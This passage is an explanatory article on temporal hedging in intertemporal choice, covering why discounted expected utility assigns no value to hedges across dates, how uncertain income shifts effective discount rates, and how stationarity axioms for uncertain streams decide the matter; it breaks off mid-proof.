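# Temporal hedging: how uncertainty about future income interacts with the discount factor in intertemporal choice

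## What is temporal hedging, and why does the standard model give it no value?

Temporal hedging means offsetting an uncertain payoff at one date with a payoff at another date that varies in the opposite direction. An ordinary hedge offsets a loss at the same date, as when insurance pays a farmer in the same summer that drought ruins the harvest. With a temporal hedge, the agent may still have a bad year but is less likely to have several in a row. Discounted expected utility, the standard model of intertemporal choice (how agents rank plans whose consequences arrive over time), gives a temporal hedge no value.

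Bastianello and Faro (2022), in *Choquet expected discounted utility*, use the example of a firm to illustrate the problem. In 2021, the firm must decide whether to invest in solar technology or a carbon plant. If the Democrats win the 2022 election, they will pay a subsidy of 10 to firms that went green. If the Republicans win, they will pay 10 to firms that produce energy the traditional way. A manager who thinks the two parties are equally likely to win has no reason to prefer one investment to the other.

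Now suppose that the Republicans, who are in office, have to postpone any subsidy to 2023 for budget reasons. They promise to cut taxes in 2022 if they win, and the cut is worth 7 to the firm whatever it has built. The firm then faces these payoffs:

| Investment | Democrats win: 2022 | Democrats win: 2023 | Republicans win: 2022 | Republicans win: 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
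| Carbon | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The two investments now differ, even though both get the same tax cut and the subsidies have only been postponed by a year. Solar gives the firm one good year whoever wins, through the tax cut under the Republicans or the subsidy under the Democrats, while carbon gives it two good years if the Republicans win and none if the Democrats do. The tax cut is a temporal hedge for the solar investor because it pays when the subsidy does not. For the carbon investor, it makes the outcome depend even more on a Republican victory. A cautious manager may well prefer solar, and Bastianello and Faro allow that a confident one may prefer carbon. But a manager with discounted expected utility who was indifferent before the postponement must still be indifferent after it.

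### States, dates and two kinds of uncertainty

A *state of the world* settles everything that is uncertain; in the example there are two, one for each winner. A *stream*, which theorists also call an act, specifies what the agent receives at each date in each state, so each row of the table is a stream. The agent picks a stream once, at date 0, before learning anything about the state. The agent then learns more over time, and a payoff can depend only on what the agent knows when it arrives. This limits which hedges are possible. A payment in 2021 can't offset the result of an election in 2022, but the tax cut can, because the winner is known by the time it arrives.

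Uncertainty comes in two forms. Under *risk* the agent knows the probabilities, as with the toss of a fair coin. Under *ambiguity* the agent has no single probability to work with. The classic example is a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No probability fits both choices, because red and black in the second urn would each need a chance below one half, and the two chances must add up to one.

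An election is closer to the second urn than to a coin. The manager's indifference at the start shows that neither party looks likelier to win, but the manager may firmly believe the odds are even or have no idea what they are. Theorists have studied hedging over time in both settings, under different names. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, calls the behaviour intertemporal hedging and treats probabilities as the agent's own judgements. He traces conceptually similar conditions for known probabilities to earlier work by Richard on multivariate risk aversion and by Epstein and Tanny on correlation aversion.

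### Discounted expected utility

The standard model needs two ingredients besides probabilities. *Period utility*, written u, gives the utility of what the agent receives at a single date. The *discount factor*, written β and lying between 0 and 1, is the weight that one period of delay puts on utility. With β = 0.9, utility that arrives next year counts for 90 percent of the same utility now, and utility in two years for 81 percent. Economists often quote a discount rate ρ instead, where β = 1/(1 + ρ); for a firm, as Bastianello and Faro remark, the natural choice of ρ is the interest rate. If cₜ stands for what the agent receives at date t, the value of a stream is

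V = E[ Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ) ].

We first calculate the lifetime utility of the stream in each state by discounting the utility at each date and adding up the results. We then average these lifetime utilities across states, weighting each by the probability of its state.

One can also do it the other way round, averaging over states first, date by date, and discounting and adding afterwards. Textbooks usually print this second form:

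V = Σₜ βᵗ E[ u(cₜ) ].

Bastianello and Faro prove that the two forms agree. The proof is short because, in their setting, payoffs are bounded and each stream depends on finitely many events. Let these events have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and let cₜ(i) be the payoff at date t in event i. The first form is Σᵢ pᵢ Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ(i)) and the second is Σₜ βᵗ Σᵢ pᵢ u(cₜ(i)). Both add the same terms, one for each pair of a date and an event. The infinite sum over dates converges because β is below 1, so the order of addition doesn't change the total.

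This step removes the value of the hedge. In the second form, each expectation depends only on the odds of the payoffs at one date, and no term links the payoff at one date to the payoff at another. V therefore doesn't depend on whether good years tend to follow good years or bad ones. In the election example, both investments offer the tax cut in 2022 if the Republicans win and even odds of 10 in 2023, so the odds of each payoff are the same at each date.

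A coin makes the point with numbers. Suppose that the agent receives either 1 or 0 at date 1 and again at date 2, that u(1) = 1 and u(0) = 0, and that β = 0.9. A payoff of 1 then adds 0.9 to lifetime utility at date 1 and 0.81 at date 2. There are several ways to arrange matters so that the odds at each date are even:

| Arrangement | Possible lifetime utilities, all equally likely | V |
|---|---|---|
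| One toss settles both dates: heads pays 1 twice, tails pays nothing | 1.71 or 0 | 0.855 |
| A fresh toss at each date | 1.71, 0.9, 0.81 or 0 | 0.855 |
| One toss, opposite payoffs: heads pays at date 1, tails at date 2 | 0.9 or 0.81 | 0.855 |

The last arrangement is a nearly complete temporal hedge, since lifetime utility stays between 0.81 and 0.9 however the coin lands. In the first, the agent gets everything or nothing. The standard model values every arrangement at 0.855. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares longer versions of the first two arrangements, one with a single toss for all dates and the other with a toss at every date, and notes that a hedging motive favors the repeated tosses. The standard model leaves no room for this motive, a testable prediction that does not seem to hold up well. *Toward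 an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) cites experiments by Andersen and colleagues and by Rohde and Yu that found aversion to correlation over time.

### Smoothing across states and smoothing across dates

The standard model gives temporal hedging no value even though it allows for risk aversion. An agent with concave u, for whom each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, prefers a sure 8 to a coin toss between 16 and 0. One would expect such an agent to value a hedge.

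This does not happen because the same u also governs how much the agent dislikes ups and downs over time. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, describe the trade-off with the two kinds of coin toss. A single toss for all dates gives perfect smoothing over time but adds risk, because a bad draw lasts forever. With a new toss at each date, good and bad draws can offset each other, but outcomes are no longer smooth over time.

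In a simple example without discounting, utility u is the square root of consumption, and one coin toss determines whether an agent gets 16 or 0 at each of two dates. In the *persistent* stream, the agent gets 16 at both dates after heads and 0 at both after tails. Lifetime utility is 4 + 4 = 8 after heads and 0 after tails, so it averages 4. In the *hedged* stream, the agent gets 16 and then 0 after heads, and 0 and then 16 after tails, so lifetime utility is 4 for certain.

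A steady 8 at each date, whatever the coin shows, is worth 2√8, or about 5.66. The persistent and hedged streams both fall short of this by 1.66. In the persistent stream, consumption is constant within each state, so the whole shortfall comes from variation across states. In the hedged stream, it comes from variation across dates. Hedging therefore loses across time exactly what it gains across states. A more concave u would increase both shortfalls by the same amount, so the model gives a temporal hedge no value however risk averse the agent is.

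In other words, the agent is averse to risk in consumption at a date but neutral towards risk in lifetime utility. The formula applies u to each payoff separately and then takes a plain average of the sums, so an even chance of a lifetime utility of 8 or 0 counts as much as a certain 4. Stanca makes the same point about future utility as seen from today, which is steady with repeated tosses and volatile with a single toss, although the standard model does not penalize the volatility.

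The standard model treats the two kinds of smoothing as equally important because it assumes that utility adds up both across states and across dates. The usual defence of the first assumption is that only one state occurs, and it is hard to see why the enjoyment of what one has should depend on what one would have had in another. That defence does not carry over to dates, because the same person lives through all of them. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that if utility adds up over dates, a choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on where one ate last night. Nor can a person prefer a level course of utility to one that rises and falls but has the same discounted sum. They find no compelling rationale for assuming additivity over dates, and neither did the economists who gave the model its form.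 Paul Samuelson, who introduced discounted utility in 1937, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum.

So additivity over dates is more doubtful in principle than additivity across states, though the Ellsberg paradox casts doubt on the latter too. The failure of either is enough for temporal hedging to have value. Kochov's *Stationary Cardinal Utility* compares two alternatives. One keeps probabilities and lets the discount factor vary with consumption. The other keeps the discount factor constant and has the agent judge each stream by the worst of several probabilities. The two have little else in common, but both can produce a demand for temporal hedges. The companion article, *Time and No Lotteries* (Kochov 2015), starts from the demand itself. Its agent gains more from smoothing across states than across time, which Kochov interprets as the form that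 ambiguity aversion takes over time.

### Koopmans' axioms for certain streams

Economists used the discounted sum before anyone had explained the behaviour behind it. Tjalling Koopmans gave that explanation, for consumption streams without uncertainty, in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He started from an agent's rankings of whole consumption programmes and asked which conditions on those rankings lead to impatience and, with enough of them, to the discounted sum. Two of these conditions matter most.

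The first is *stationarity*. Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, explain it with a doctoral candidate who is indifferent between the salaries that two universities offer:

| Offer | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University x | 10 | 20 | 1 | … |
| University y | 5 | 23 | 2 | … |
| University x, postponed | 7 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| University y, postponed | 7 | 5 | 23 | 2 |

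A new law moves the start of the academic year to October and requires both universities to pay 7 in September as compensation. All other payments are delayed by a month. Stationarity requires that the candidate remain indifferent between them. More generally, the ranking of two streams must stay the same when both are delayed by one period and the same payoff is added at the start. The ranking must also stay the same when two streams begin with the same payoff, and that payoff is removed and the rest moved one period earlier.

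The second condition is *time separability*. Suppose the two offers differed only in September and October, with one paying 10 and then 20, and the other 5 and then 23. Time separability requires that the choice between them not depend on the pay they share from November on. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) paraphrases this as trade-offs between today and tomorrow being independent of later consumption.

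Discounted utility has both properties. Putting a payoff z in front of a stream x changes its value from V(x) to u(z) + βV(x). Doing the same to another stream also multiplies its value by β and adds u(z), so the order of the two stays the same. Separability holds because the utilities from the third period on are the same in both sums and cancel. The converse is harder to prove. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that an agent who ranks streams consistently, satisfies the two conditions, and meets some technical requirements must behave as if maximising Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ), with exactly one possible value of β. The requirements include continuity and that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on the ranking. Their version also corrects the original, in which Koopmans never specified which streams the agent was ranking and overlooked that his axioms forced utility to be bounded.

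Both conditions can be disputed as descriptions of how people behave. Koopmans conceded that "one cannot claim a high degree of realism" for independence between dates. Frederick and colleagues report from several experiments that people who would take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow would also take 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 in 30. This pattern conflicts with stationarity, because delaying both payments by a month reverses the preference. The theory of temporal hedging mostly leaves it out and keeps the discount factor independent of the date, so any value a hedge has in the theory comes from something other than a changing discount factor.

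When streams are certain, there is nothing to hedge, so Koopmans' axioms bear on hedging only if they are extended to uncertain streams. The tax cut in the election example plays the same role as the September compensation: both streams are delayed by a year, and the same payoff fills the gap. The only difference is that this payoff depends on who wins. The value of a temporal hedge depends on whether stationarity should cover insertions of this kind.

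### Delay, uncertainty and the timing of news

Everyday talk about "an uncertain future" mixes three attitudes that are useful to separate. The first is the attitude to delay, which β expresses. Early writers did not separate it from other causes of impatience. John Rae, who founded the study of intertemporal choice in 1834, listed the uncertainty of life among those causes and noted that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts. Frederick and colleagues therefore use *time discounting* for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and reserve *time preference* for the preference for utility now over utility later. In discounted expected utility, β is usually read as time preference in this narrow sense, and uncertainty about payoffs is handled by the expectation.

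People also have an attitude toward not knowing which payoff they will receive. The standard model has no separate parameter for this attitude, because the utility function u has to represent both it and the desire for steady consumption over time.

An agent's attitude to when uncertainty ends is a separate matter. Stanca describes a gamble in which consumption is 0 until a final date, when it is either 1 or 0 depending on a coin toss. The toss can happen early or late, but the agent can do nothing with the result in the meantime. Under discounted expected utility the agent is indifferent to the timing of the toss, though other agents might want to know at once. Such a preference doesn't affect the choice in the election example, because the manager learns the winner in 2022 with either investment and only the payment dates differ. It can affect the choice between the coin arrangements, because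 a single toss for all dates reveals the whole future at the start. An agent who likes early news therefore has a reason to favour the single toss, even though a dislike of long runs of bad luck is a reason to avoid it.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, distinguish a taste for learning early what one will consume, which is purely psychological, from the value of early news about income, which can be considerable for planning. The distinction matters once the agent can save. Even an agent with standard preferences can use early news about income, because someone who finds out in January how much they will earn in December can adjust their spending in the months between.

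## How does uncertain future income change the discount rate in the standard model?

A hedge across dates has no value under discounted expected utility, but uncertainty about future income still affects the discount rate that an observer would infer from an agent's choices. This is because the agent's chance of being poor at a future date affects what a payment at that date is worth today.

Take an agent who consumes c₀ today and an uncertain amount cₜ at date t, and offer this agent a small extra payoff x at date t, which may itself depend on the state. The payoff raises utility at date t by about u′(cₜ)x, where u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Seen from today, the gain is βᵗE[u′(cₜ)x]. Giving up a small amount p today costs u′(c₀)p. The agent is indifferent when the gain equals the cost, so the payoff is worth

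p = βᵗ E[u′(cₜ)x] / u′(c₀).

For a payoff of one unit in every state, this becomes βᵗE[u′(cₜ)]/u′(c₀), the *effective* discount factor, which is the price today of a sure unit at date t. It multiplies the *pure* discount factor β, which expresses impatience and is compounded over t periods, by a ratio that depends on how rich the agent expects to be.

Suppose that u′(c) = 1/c² and that the agent consumes 100 today. A unit is then worth four times as much to the agent at a consumption of 50 as at 100, and 0.44 times as much at 150. If income at date t is either 50 or 150 with equal odds, and the agent consumes whatever arrives, the formula gives these values:

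| Income at date t | Payoff at date t | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 1 for certain | 1.00 βᵗ |
| 50 or 150 | 1 for certain | 2.22 βᵗ |
| 50 or 150 | 1 only if income is 50 | 2.00 βᵗ |
| 50 or 150 | 1 only if income is 150 | 0.22 βᵗ |
| 50 or 150 | 1 if a separate coin lands heads | 1.11 βᵗ |

Uncertainty more than doubles the value of the sure unit, although expected income is still 100 and β has not changed. With β = 0.9 and a delay of ten years, the pure discount factor is 0.35 and the effective discount factor is 0.77. An observer who attributed the effective factor to impatience alone would conclude that the agent discounts the future at 2.6 percent a year, when the true rate is 11 percent.

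### Hedges count only within a date

A unit that arrives only when income is 50 is worth nine times as much as a unit that arrives only when income is 150, though both have a probability of one half. The standard model thus gives full credit to an ordinary hedge. One can isolate the credit by splitting the expectation:

E[u′(cₜ)x] = E[u′(cₜ)] E[x] + Cov(u′(cₜ), x).

The product on the right is what the payoff would be worth if it were independent of income. In the example, this is the value of 1.11 for the separate coin. The covariance adds 0.89 if the unit arrives in the bad state and subtracts 0.89 if it arrives in the good one.

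Now suppose a coin toss sets income at date 1 to 50 or 150, while income at date 2 is 100 for certain. A unit paid at date 1 is worth 2.00β if it is paid only when income is 50, and 0.22β if it is paid only when income is 150. If the unit is paid at date 2 instead, it is worth 0.50β² whichever outcome it depends on, because the formula contains consumption at the date of the payoff and at no other future date.

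This result concerns consumption, and income at one date can affect consumption at another. If one bad year makes a second more likely, or if the agent spends savings to get through the first, consumption at date 2 will also be low after the bad toss. The postponed unit then has extra value, but only because it is now a hedge within date 2.

### The Ramsey rule and precautionary saving

Economists usually express the effective discount factor as a yearly rate rₜ, defined so that the factor equals e^(−rₜt). Writing δ for −ln β, the rate of pure time preference, we get

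rₜ = δ − (1/t) ln( E[u′(cₜ)] / u′(c₀) ).

When c stands for a whole society's consumption per head, this is the *social discount rate*, which governments use to weigh a public project's future benefits against its present cost. In *The consumption-based determinants of the term structure of discount rates*, Gollier (2007) separates the effects of expected growth and uncertainty on this rate. If people expect to be richer, an extra unit of consumption will be worth less to them later than now, which raises the rate. Uncertainty about their future consumption lowers the rate if marginal utility is convex in consumption, meaning that the third derivative of u is positive. Economists call an agent with this kind of utility function *prudent*.

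Prudence is different from risk aversion, which only requires marginal utility to fall as consumption rises. Suppose marginal utility falls in a straight line, as with u′(c) = 200 − c. It is then 150 at an income of 50 and 50 at an income of 150. The average is 100, the same as at an income of 100, so a sure unit is worth βᵗ with or without the uncertainty. This agent would still pay three times as much for a unit in the bad state as for one in the good state. Risk aversion alone makes a hedge within a date valuable, but uncertainty changes the discount rate only if the agent is also prudent or imprudent. With u′(c) = 1/c², marginal utility rises more when income drops from 100 to 50 than it falls when income climbs from 100 to 150, so the agent wants to set more aside for an uncertain date.

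The rate takes a simple form when u′(c) = c^(−γ), where γ measures relative risk aversion (it was 2 in the table), and when the growth of log consumption over t years follows a normal distribution with mean μt and variance σ²t. The ratio of marginal utilities is then the mean of e^(−γ × growth), and the usual formula for the mean of such an exponential gives exp(−γμt + ½γ²σ²t). Taking logarithms and dividing by t yields

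r = δ + γμ − ½γ²σ².

The first two terms, impatience and the effect of growth, add up to the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey's 1928 work. The last is the precautionary term.

For whole economies, the precautionary term is small. Traeger (2012), in *Why Uncertainty Matters*, calculates it using the values from William Nordhaus's climate model DICE, with δ at 1.5 percent, γ at 2 and growth at 2 percent. Without uncertainty, the discount rate is 5.5 percent. Historical swings in US consumption, which have a standard deviation of about 4 percent a year, lower it by 0.3 percentage points, and a standard deviation of 2 percent lowers it by only 0.08. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics used a rate of 1.4 percent, and the gap between his rate and Nordhaus's changes the optimal carbon tax by a factor of ten. That gap comes almost entirely from δ, γ and the growth forecast rather than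 from risk. Uncertainty had a much larger effect in the table because an income of 50 or 150 is far riskier than the yearly growth of a national economy.

Hedging within a date has a similarly small effect on public projects. If the log of a project's payoff has a standard deviation of σ_y and a correlation κ with growth over the same period, Traeger's formula adds γκσσ_y to the discount rate in the standard model. With γ = 2 and both standard deviations at 4 percent, even perfect correlation changes the rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The sign of κ is disputed for climate policy. Nordhaus argues that fast growth brings more emissions and more damage, so cutting emissions is most beneficial when people are rich. Traeger adds that severe climate damage could itself slow growth, in which case emissions cuts would work as a hedge, with their largest benefits coming when people are poor.

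Traeger attributes the small size of these effects to the model. In *Once Upon a Time Preference* (2012), he argues that uncertainty can bother people because it makes their consumption uneven over time or because they dislike uncertainty itself, and that discounted expected utility captures only the first reason.

### Persistent shocks and distant dates

The formula above gives the same yearly rate for every horizon because expected total growth and its variance both increase in proportion to time. This changes when growth in one year helps to predict growth in the next. If good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, shocks in different years tend to reinforce each other, and distant consumption is more uncertain than the yearly variance would suggest. Gollier proves that such positive dependence between changes in consumption lowers the long-term rate if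 and only if the agent is prudent. If the dependence is between changes in log consumption, the condition is that relative prudence, −cu‴/u″, exceeds 1. When u′(c) = c^(−γ), relative prudence equals γ + 1, so this condition always holds.

In one of Gollier's examples, the economy's trend growth is either 3 percent, with probability two thirds, or zero, and nobody knows which. With γ = 2, and with δ set to cancel the ordinary precautionary term, the discount rate would be 6 percent if the trend were known to be 3 percent and 0 if it were known to be zero. The effective discount factor is the probability-weighted average of the factors in the two cases, ⅔e^(−0.06t) + ⅓. For payments in the near future, this gives a rate of about 4 percent. At 500 years the first term is almost zero, so the factor is about one third and the yearly rate is about ln(3)/500, or 0.22 percent. By then only the zero-growth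 case noticeably affects the factor, because an extra unit of consumption is worth much more if people have stayed poor.

In another example, the economy grows at 2 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of switching to zero growth, with the same chance of switching back. The discount rate starts at 4 percent and drops to 1.03 percent for payments 500 years away. Persistence explains only part of that drop. Because the economy starts in its good phase, its expected average growth is below 2 percent, and by Gollier's formula this alone would lower the rate to about 2.2 percent.

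In the standard model, persistent shocks to growth lower the discount rate for year 500 because they spread out the possible levels of consumption in that year. The falling rates don't reflect a dislike of long runs of bad years, because the model contains no such dislike. Suppose a single coin toss set consumption at every date, instead of a separate toss for each date. Good and bad levels would then come in long runs, but the odds at each date would be the same, so no discount rate would change.

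Whether rates should fall with the horizon therefore depends partly on data. Gollier uses estimates of the ratio between the variance of log output per head over long periods and the one-year variance scaled up to the same length. In the United States the ratio falls to about one third after 30 years, which implies that shocks mostly fade and rates should rise with the horizon. Over 20 years it is close to 1 in Sweden, the United Kingdom and Denmark, 1.84 in France and 2.02 in Italy. For France, with γ = 2, the rate falls from δ + 2.66 percent in the short run to δ + 1.58 percent in the long run. These records cover little more than a century, and Gollier's case for low rates over several centuries depends on the possibility of lasting changes in growth like the one that came with the industrial revolution. Gollier (2009) finds similarly that when the return on capital is uncertain instead,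 rates decline if shocks to the return persist and stay flat if they don't.

### What ambiguity adds

In the trend-growth example, the agent assigns a probability of two thirds to the higher trend and treats that probability as known. People who dislike ambiguity would be less comfortable with such a number. In *Socially efficient discounting under ambiguity aversion*, Gierlinger and Gollier (2010) give the agent several candidate distributions for future consumption and a weight for each. The agent calculates expected utility under each candidate, applies a concave function φ to each result, and takes the weighted average, so differences in expected utility across the candidates lower the value of the future.

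Suppose that trend growth is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ₀, and that η measures ambiguity aversion. With g for the growth rate of expected consumption, the rate becomes

rₜ = δ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)(σ² + σ₀²t) − ½η|1 − γ²|σ₀²t.

The factor γ(γ + 1) replaces γ² because g refers to expected consumption and μ to its logarithm. Both terms in σ₀²t grow with the horizon, but the second does so only if the agent is averse to ambiguity. Gierlinger and Gollier set δ, g and σ to 2 percent, γ to 2 and σ₀ to 1 percent. They infer from experiments on Ellsberg-style bets that η is between 5 and 10.

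| Horizon | η = 0 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.58% | 4.83% | 4.08% |
| 30 years | 4.98% | 2.73% | 0.48% |

These effects are much larger than the ordinary precautionary term, but the straight-line decline in the rate calls for caution. With η = 10, the rate turns negative after about 33 years, partly because the normal distribution allows trend growth to be arbitrarily low.

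Ambiguity aversion can also raise the discount rate. It makes the agent act as if the worse forecasts were more likely, which lowers the rate only if an extra unit is also worth more under those forecasts. Suppose the agent consumes 2 today, u(c) = −1/c, and two equally weighted forecasts for next year are a certain 2 and an even chance of 1.25 or 10. The certain 2 gives lower expected utility (−0.50 against −0.45), but also lower expected marginal utility (0.25 against 0.325). An agent indifferent to ambiguity values a sure unit next year at 1.15β. An agent who considers only the worse forecast values it at 1.00β and so discounts more heavily. Gierlinger and Gollier give conditions that rule out such cases. For example, it is enough that all risk-averse agents would rank the forecasts in the same order, that the agent is prudent, and that ambiguity aversion does not increase with expected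 utility.

Traeger objects to how this model separates the effects of ambiguity and known risk. The agent can dislike ambiguity more than uneven consumption, but the model still ties aversion to known risks to aversion to unevenness, as the standard model does. Estimates from asset prices suggest that people are far more averse to known risks than to unevenness. When Traeger separates the two, known risk alone lowers the rate by an extra amount about 33 times the standard precautionary term. Some of the apparent effect of ambiguity may therefore come from ordinary risk aversion, which the model can't represent separately.

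### Why measured discount rates mix impatience with income

Experiments on time preference typically ask people to choose between money now and more money later. Someone who is indifferent between 100 now and 150 in a year appears to have a discount factor of 0.67. By the formula for p, this is the effective factor, which equals β only if the person expects an extra unit of money to be worth the same in a year as it is today.

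A predictable raise alone can distort the measurement. Let β be 0.95, let marginal utility again be 1/c², and let income rise from 100 today to 120 next year and stay there. A dollar in a year is worth 0.95 × (100/120)², or 0.66, of a dollar today. A dollar in two years is worth 0.95 of a dollar in one year, because income no longer changes. The person seems very impatient about the coming year and patient afterwards, a pattern economists call *present bias*, though the true discount factor is constant.

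Uncertain income can produce different patterns of measured discount rates even when all agents have the same constant β. Boyarchenko and Levendorskǐi (2010), in *Discounting When Income Is Stochastic and Discounted Utility Anomalies*, model income that fluctuates around a long-run average and tends to return to it. Agents well below their average expect their income to rise, so they value money now highly, and their measured discount rates fall with the delay. Rates rise with the delay for agents above their average, and first rise and then fall for those in between.

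These results require that people can't borrow freely against their future income. Someone who can borrow and lend freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate, so the choice would reveal neither impatience nor income expectations. Epper (2017), in *Income Expectations, Limited Liquidity, and Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, therefore considers people who have little cash, cannot borrow cheaply and expect to earn more soon. They will want new money earlier than their impatience alone would suggest. Epper shows that, within the standard model, this can produce discount rates far above market interest rates, discount rates that fall with the delay and the size of the reward, and heavier discounting of gains than of losses. The same argument can explain why a sizeable minority have measured rates that rise with the delay, if they expect their income to fall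 and cannot save enough beforehand. As evidence, Epper cites Carvalho, Meier and Wang, who found that low-income households in the United States showed present bias shortly before payday but not shortly after.

Ambrus, Ásgeirsdóttir and colleagues (2015), in *Compensated Discount Functions*, tried to remove the influence of income directly. In June 2010, 116 Reykjavik residents drawn at random from the census chose between a sum of 200 to 22,000 Icelandic kronur, paid one week after the session, and 20,000 kronur (about 165 dollars), paid one or two years after that. They then made the same choices again, but this time the later payment would arrive only if their after-tax income, adjusted for inflation, stayed within 4 percent of its current level. Iceland's tax authority could check this promptly.

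In the formula for p, the condition means that the reward is paid only in states where marginal utility is the same as today. The marginal utilities cancel, so the value of one unit is βᵗ times the probability that income stays constant. To find that probability, the experimenters asked participants to choose between two donations to a charity, one paid only if their income stayed constant and one paid with a stated probability. If someone values the conditional 20,000 at 9,000 today and puts the probability of constant income at one half, the corrected discount factor is 9,000/(0.5 × 20,000) = 0.9. The method assumes that people spend the reward when they get it and that constant income means constant consumption.

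Without the condition, participants showed the usual present bias. The discount factor for the first year was on average 0.895 times the factor for the second, where 1 would mean no bias. Among the 31 people whose income then stayed within 10 percent of its starting level for two years, the ratio was 0.972, not significantly different from 1. Among the 11 people whose income rose by more than 10 percent in the first year and then levelled off, it was 0.792, as the theory predicts, though the group is too small for a firm conclusion. The corrected discount factors were higher than the uncorrected ones in both years and showed no significant present bias.

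The comparison between people with stable and unstable incomes is the more convincing half of this evidence. It relies on simple questions, and the gap of 0.108 between the groups shrinks only to 0.10 after controlling for age, education and other characteristics. The corrected discount factors are less reliable because some participants' answers implied implausibly high values, and dividing by a probability that people report with error tends to inflate the result. A direct test of whether the correction reduces present bias gives p = 0.24 by one method and p = 0.033 by another. Ambrus and colleagues also cite a two-year field study by Meier and Sprenger in which changes in measured time preference were not correlated with changes in income. Both findings can be right, because income changes that people did not foresee would not have affected their earlier choices.

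## How does a stationarity axiom decide whether a hedge across time has value?

Extending Koopmans' stationarity axiom to uncertain streams requires choosing when news about the payoffs arrives if the payoffs are delayed, and which payoffs may fill the periods left empty. The second choice determines whether a temporal hedge can have value.

### Postponing the payoff, or the news as well

An uncertain payoff has two dates, one when the agent learns its size and one when it arrives. One can move only the arrival, as the Republicans did when they postponed the subsidy to 2023 while the election stayed in 2022. Or one can move both, so that the firm also has to wait until 2023 to learn who won. Bastianello and Faro move only the arrival, as Kochov did before them, and cite work by Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand in which both dates move.

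A stationarity axiom that delays only the payoff lengthens the wait between news and payoff, so it assumes that the agent doesn't mind a longer wait. An axiom that delays both the news and the payoff keeps the wait the same, which suits an agent who cares when news arrives. But this second axiom doesn't apply to the hedge in the election example. If the election also moved to 2023, nobody would know the winner in 2022, so a tax cut in 2022 could not depend on who won.

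Even with the news held fixed, only a payoff that is the same in every state can be inserted at the start, because at date 0 the agent knows nothing about the state. Bastianello and Faro therefore allow insertions at any date t. This adds nothing when streams involve no uncertainty, because Koopmans' axiom for insertions at the start is then equivalent to the same axiom for insertions at any date. It adds a great deal when streams are uncertain, because the inserted payoff may now vary with the state.

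### Four stationarity axioms

Let d be a list of certain payoffs before date t, and let e and e′ be certain payoffs after it. Let f, g and h be uncertain payoffs whose values the agent learns by date t. The stream (d, f, e) is uncertain only at date t. Inserting h at date t and moving f and e one period later gives the stream (d, h, f, e). We write ≿ for "at least as good as" and ∼ for "exactly as good as".

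*Strong Stationarity* allows any h to fill the gap:

(d, f, e) ≿ (d, g, e′) if and only if (d, h, f, e) ≿ (d, h, g, e′).

In the election example, f is the subsidy for solar, g is the subsidy for carbon and h is the tax cut. A manager who was indifferent before the postponement must still be indifferent after it, so the hedge has no value.

*Comonotonic Stationarity* requires this equivalence only when h is comonotonic with both f and g. Two payoffs are comonotonic if they never move in opposite directions from one state to another. The tax cut is comonotonic with the carbon subsidy, since both pay under the Republicans, but not with the solar subsidy. The axiom therefore allows the manager to prefer either investment after the postponement.

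*Pessimistic Stationarity* adds a one-way rule to Comonotonic Stationarity. If h is comonotonic with g, but not necessarily with f, then

(d, f, e) ≿ (d, g, e′) implies (d, h, f, e) ≿ (d, h, g, e′).

Here h may hedge f but cannot hedge g, so inserting h can only favor f over g. A manager who was indifferent may now move to solar but not to carbon.

*Path Stationarity* allows only a certain payoff x, which goes in at the start:

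(d, f, e) ≿ (d, g, e′) if and only if (x, d, f, e) ≿ (x, d, g, e′).

Since x is the same in every state, it cannot hedge anything. The axiom instead restricts how the agent's attitude to uncertainty varies with delay. As Kochov explains in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, apart from the passage of time, the agent would pay the same premium to avoid the uncertainty whether an event affects consumption soon or much later.

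Bastianello and Faro show that the axioms form a chain from the strongest to the weakest:

Strong ⇒ Pessimistic ⇒ Comonotonic ⇒ Path ⇒ Koopmans' original axiom.

The last two steps hold because a certain payoff is comonotonic with every other payoff and certain streams are a special case of uncertain ones. None of the axioms alone determines how the agent values streams. All the theorems below also assume continuity, time separability for certain streams, and *monotonicity*, meaning that one stream is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every state. With these, an agent who knows the state ranks streams by Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ) with a constant β, as in Koopmans' theorem. The models differ only in how the agent handles uncertainty about the state.

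### Strong Stationarity leads back to the standard model

Bastianello and Faro prove that, under these basic axioms, an agent satisfies Strong Stationarity if and only if the agent maximises discounted expected utility. The probability and the discount factor are unique, and period utility is unique up to its zero point and unit. Probability does not appear in the axioms, so the proof constructs it from the agent's choices.

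The first step is to replace each stream by the lifetime utility it yields in each state. By monotonicity, two streams with the same lifetime utility in every state are equally good. One can therefore write I(a) for the certain lifetime utility that the agent finds exactly as good as the uncertain lifetime utility a. Inserting a payoff with utility c and postponing the rest changes a into c + βa. Strong Stationarity then means that two equally good lifetime utilities remain equally good when the same c is added to both, whatever c is. (The factor β drops out, because delay scales all values by β.)

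Now a is by definition as good as the certain amount I(a). If we add b to both, they must still be equally good, so I(a + b) = I(I(a) + b). Adding a certain amount to b simply raises its value by that amount, which gives

I(a + b) = I(a) + I(b).

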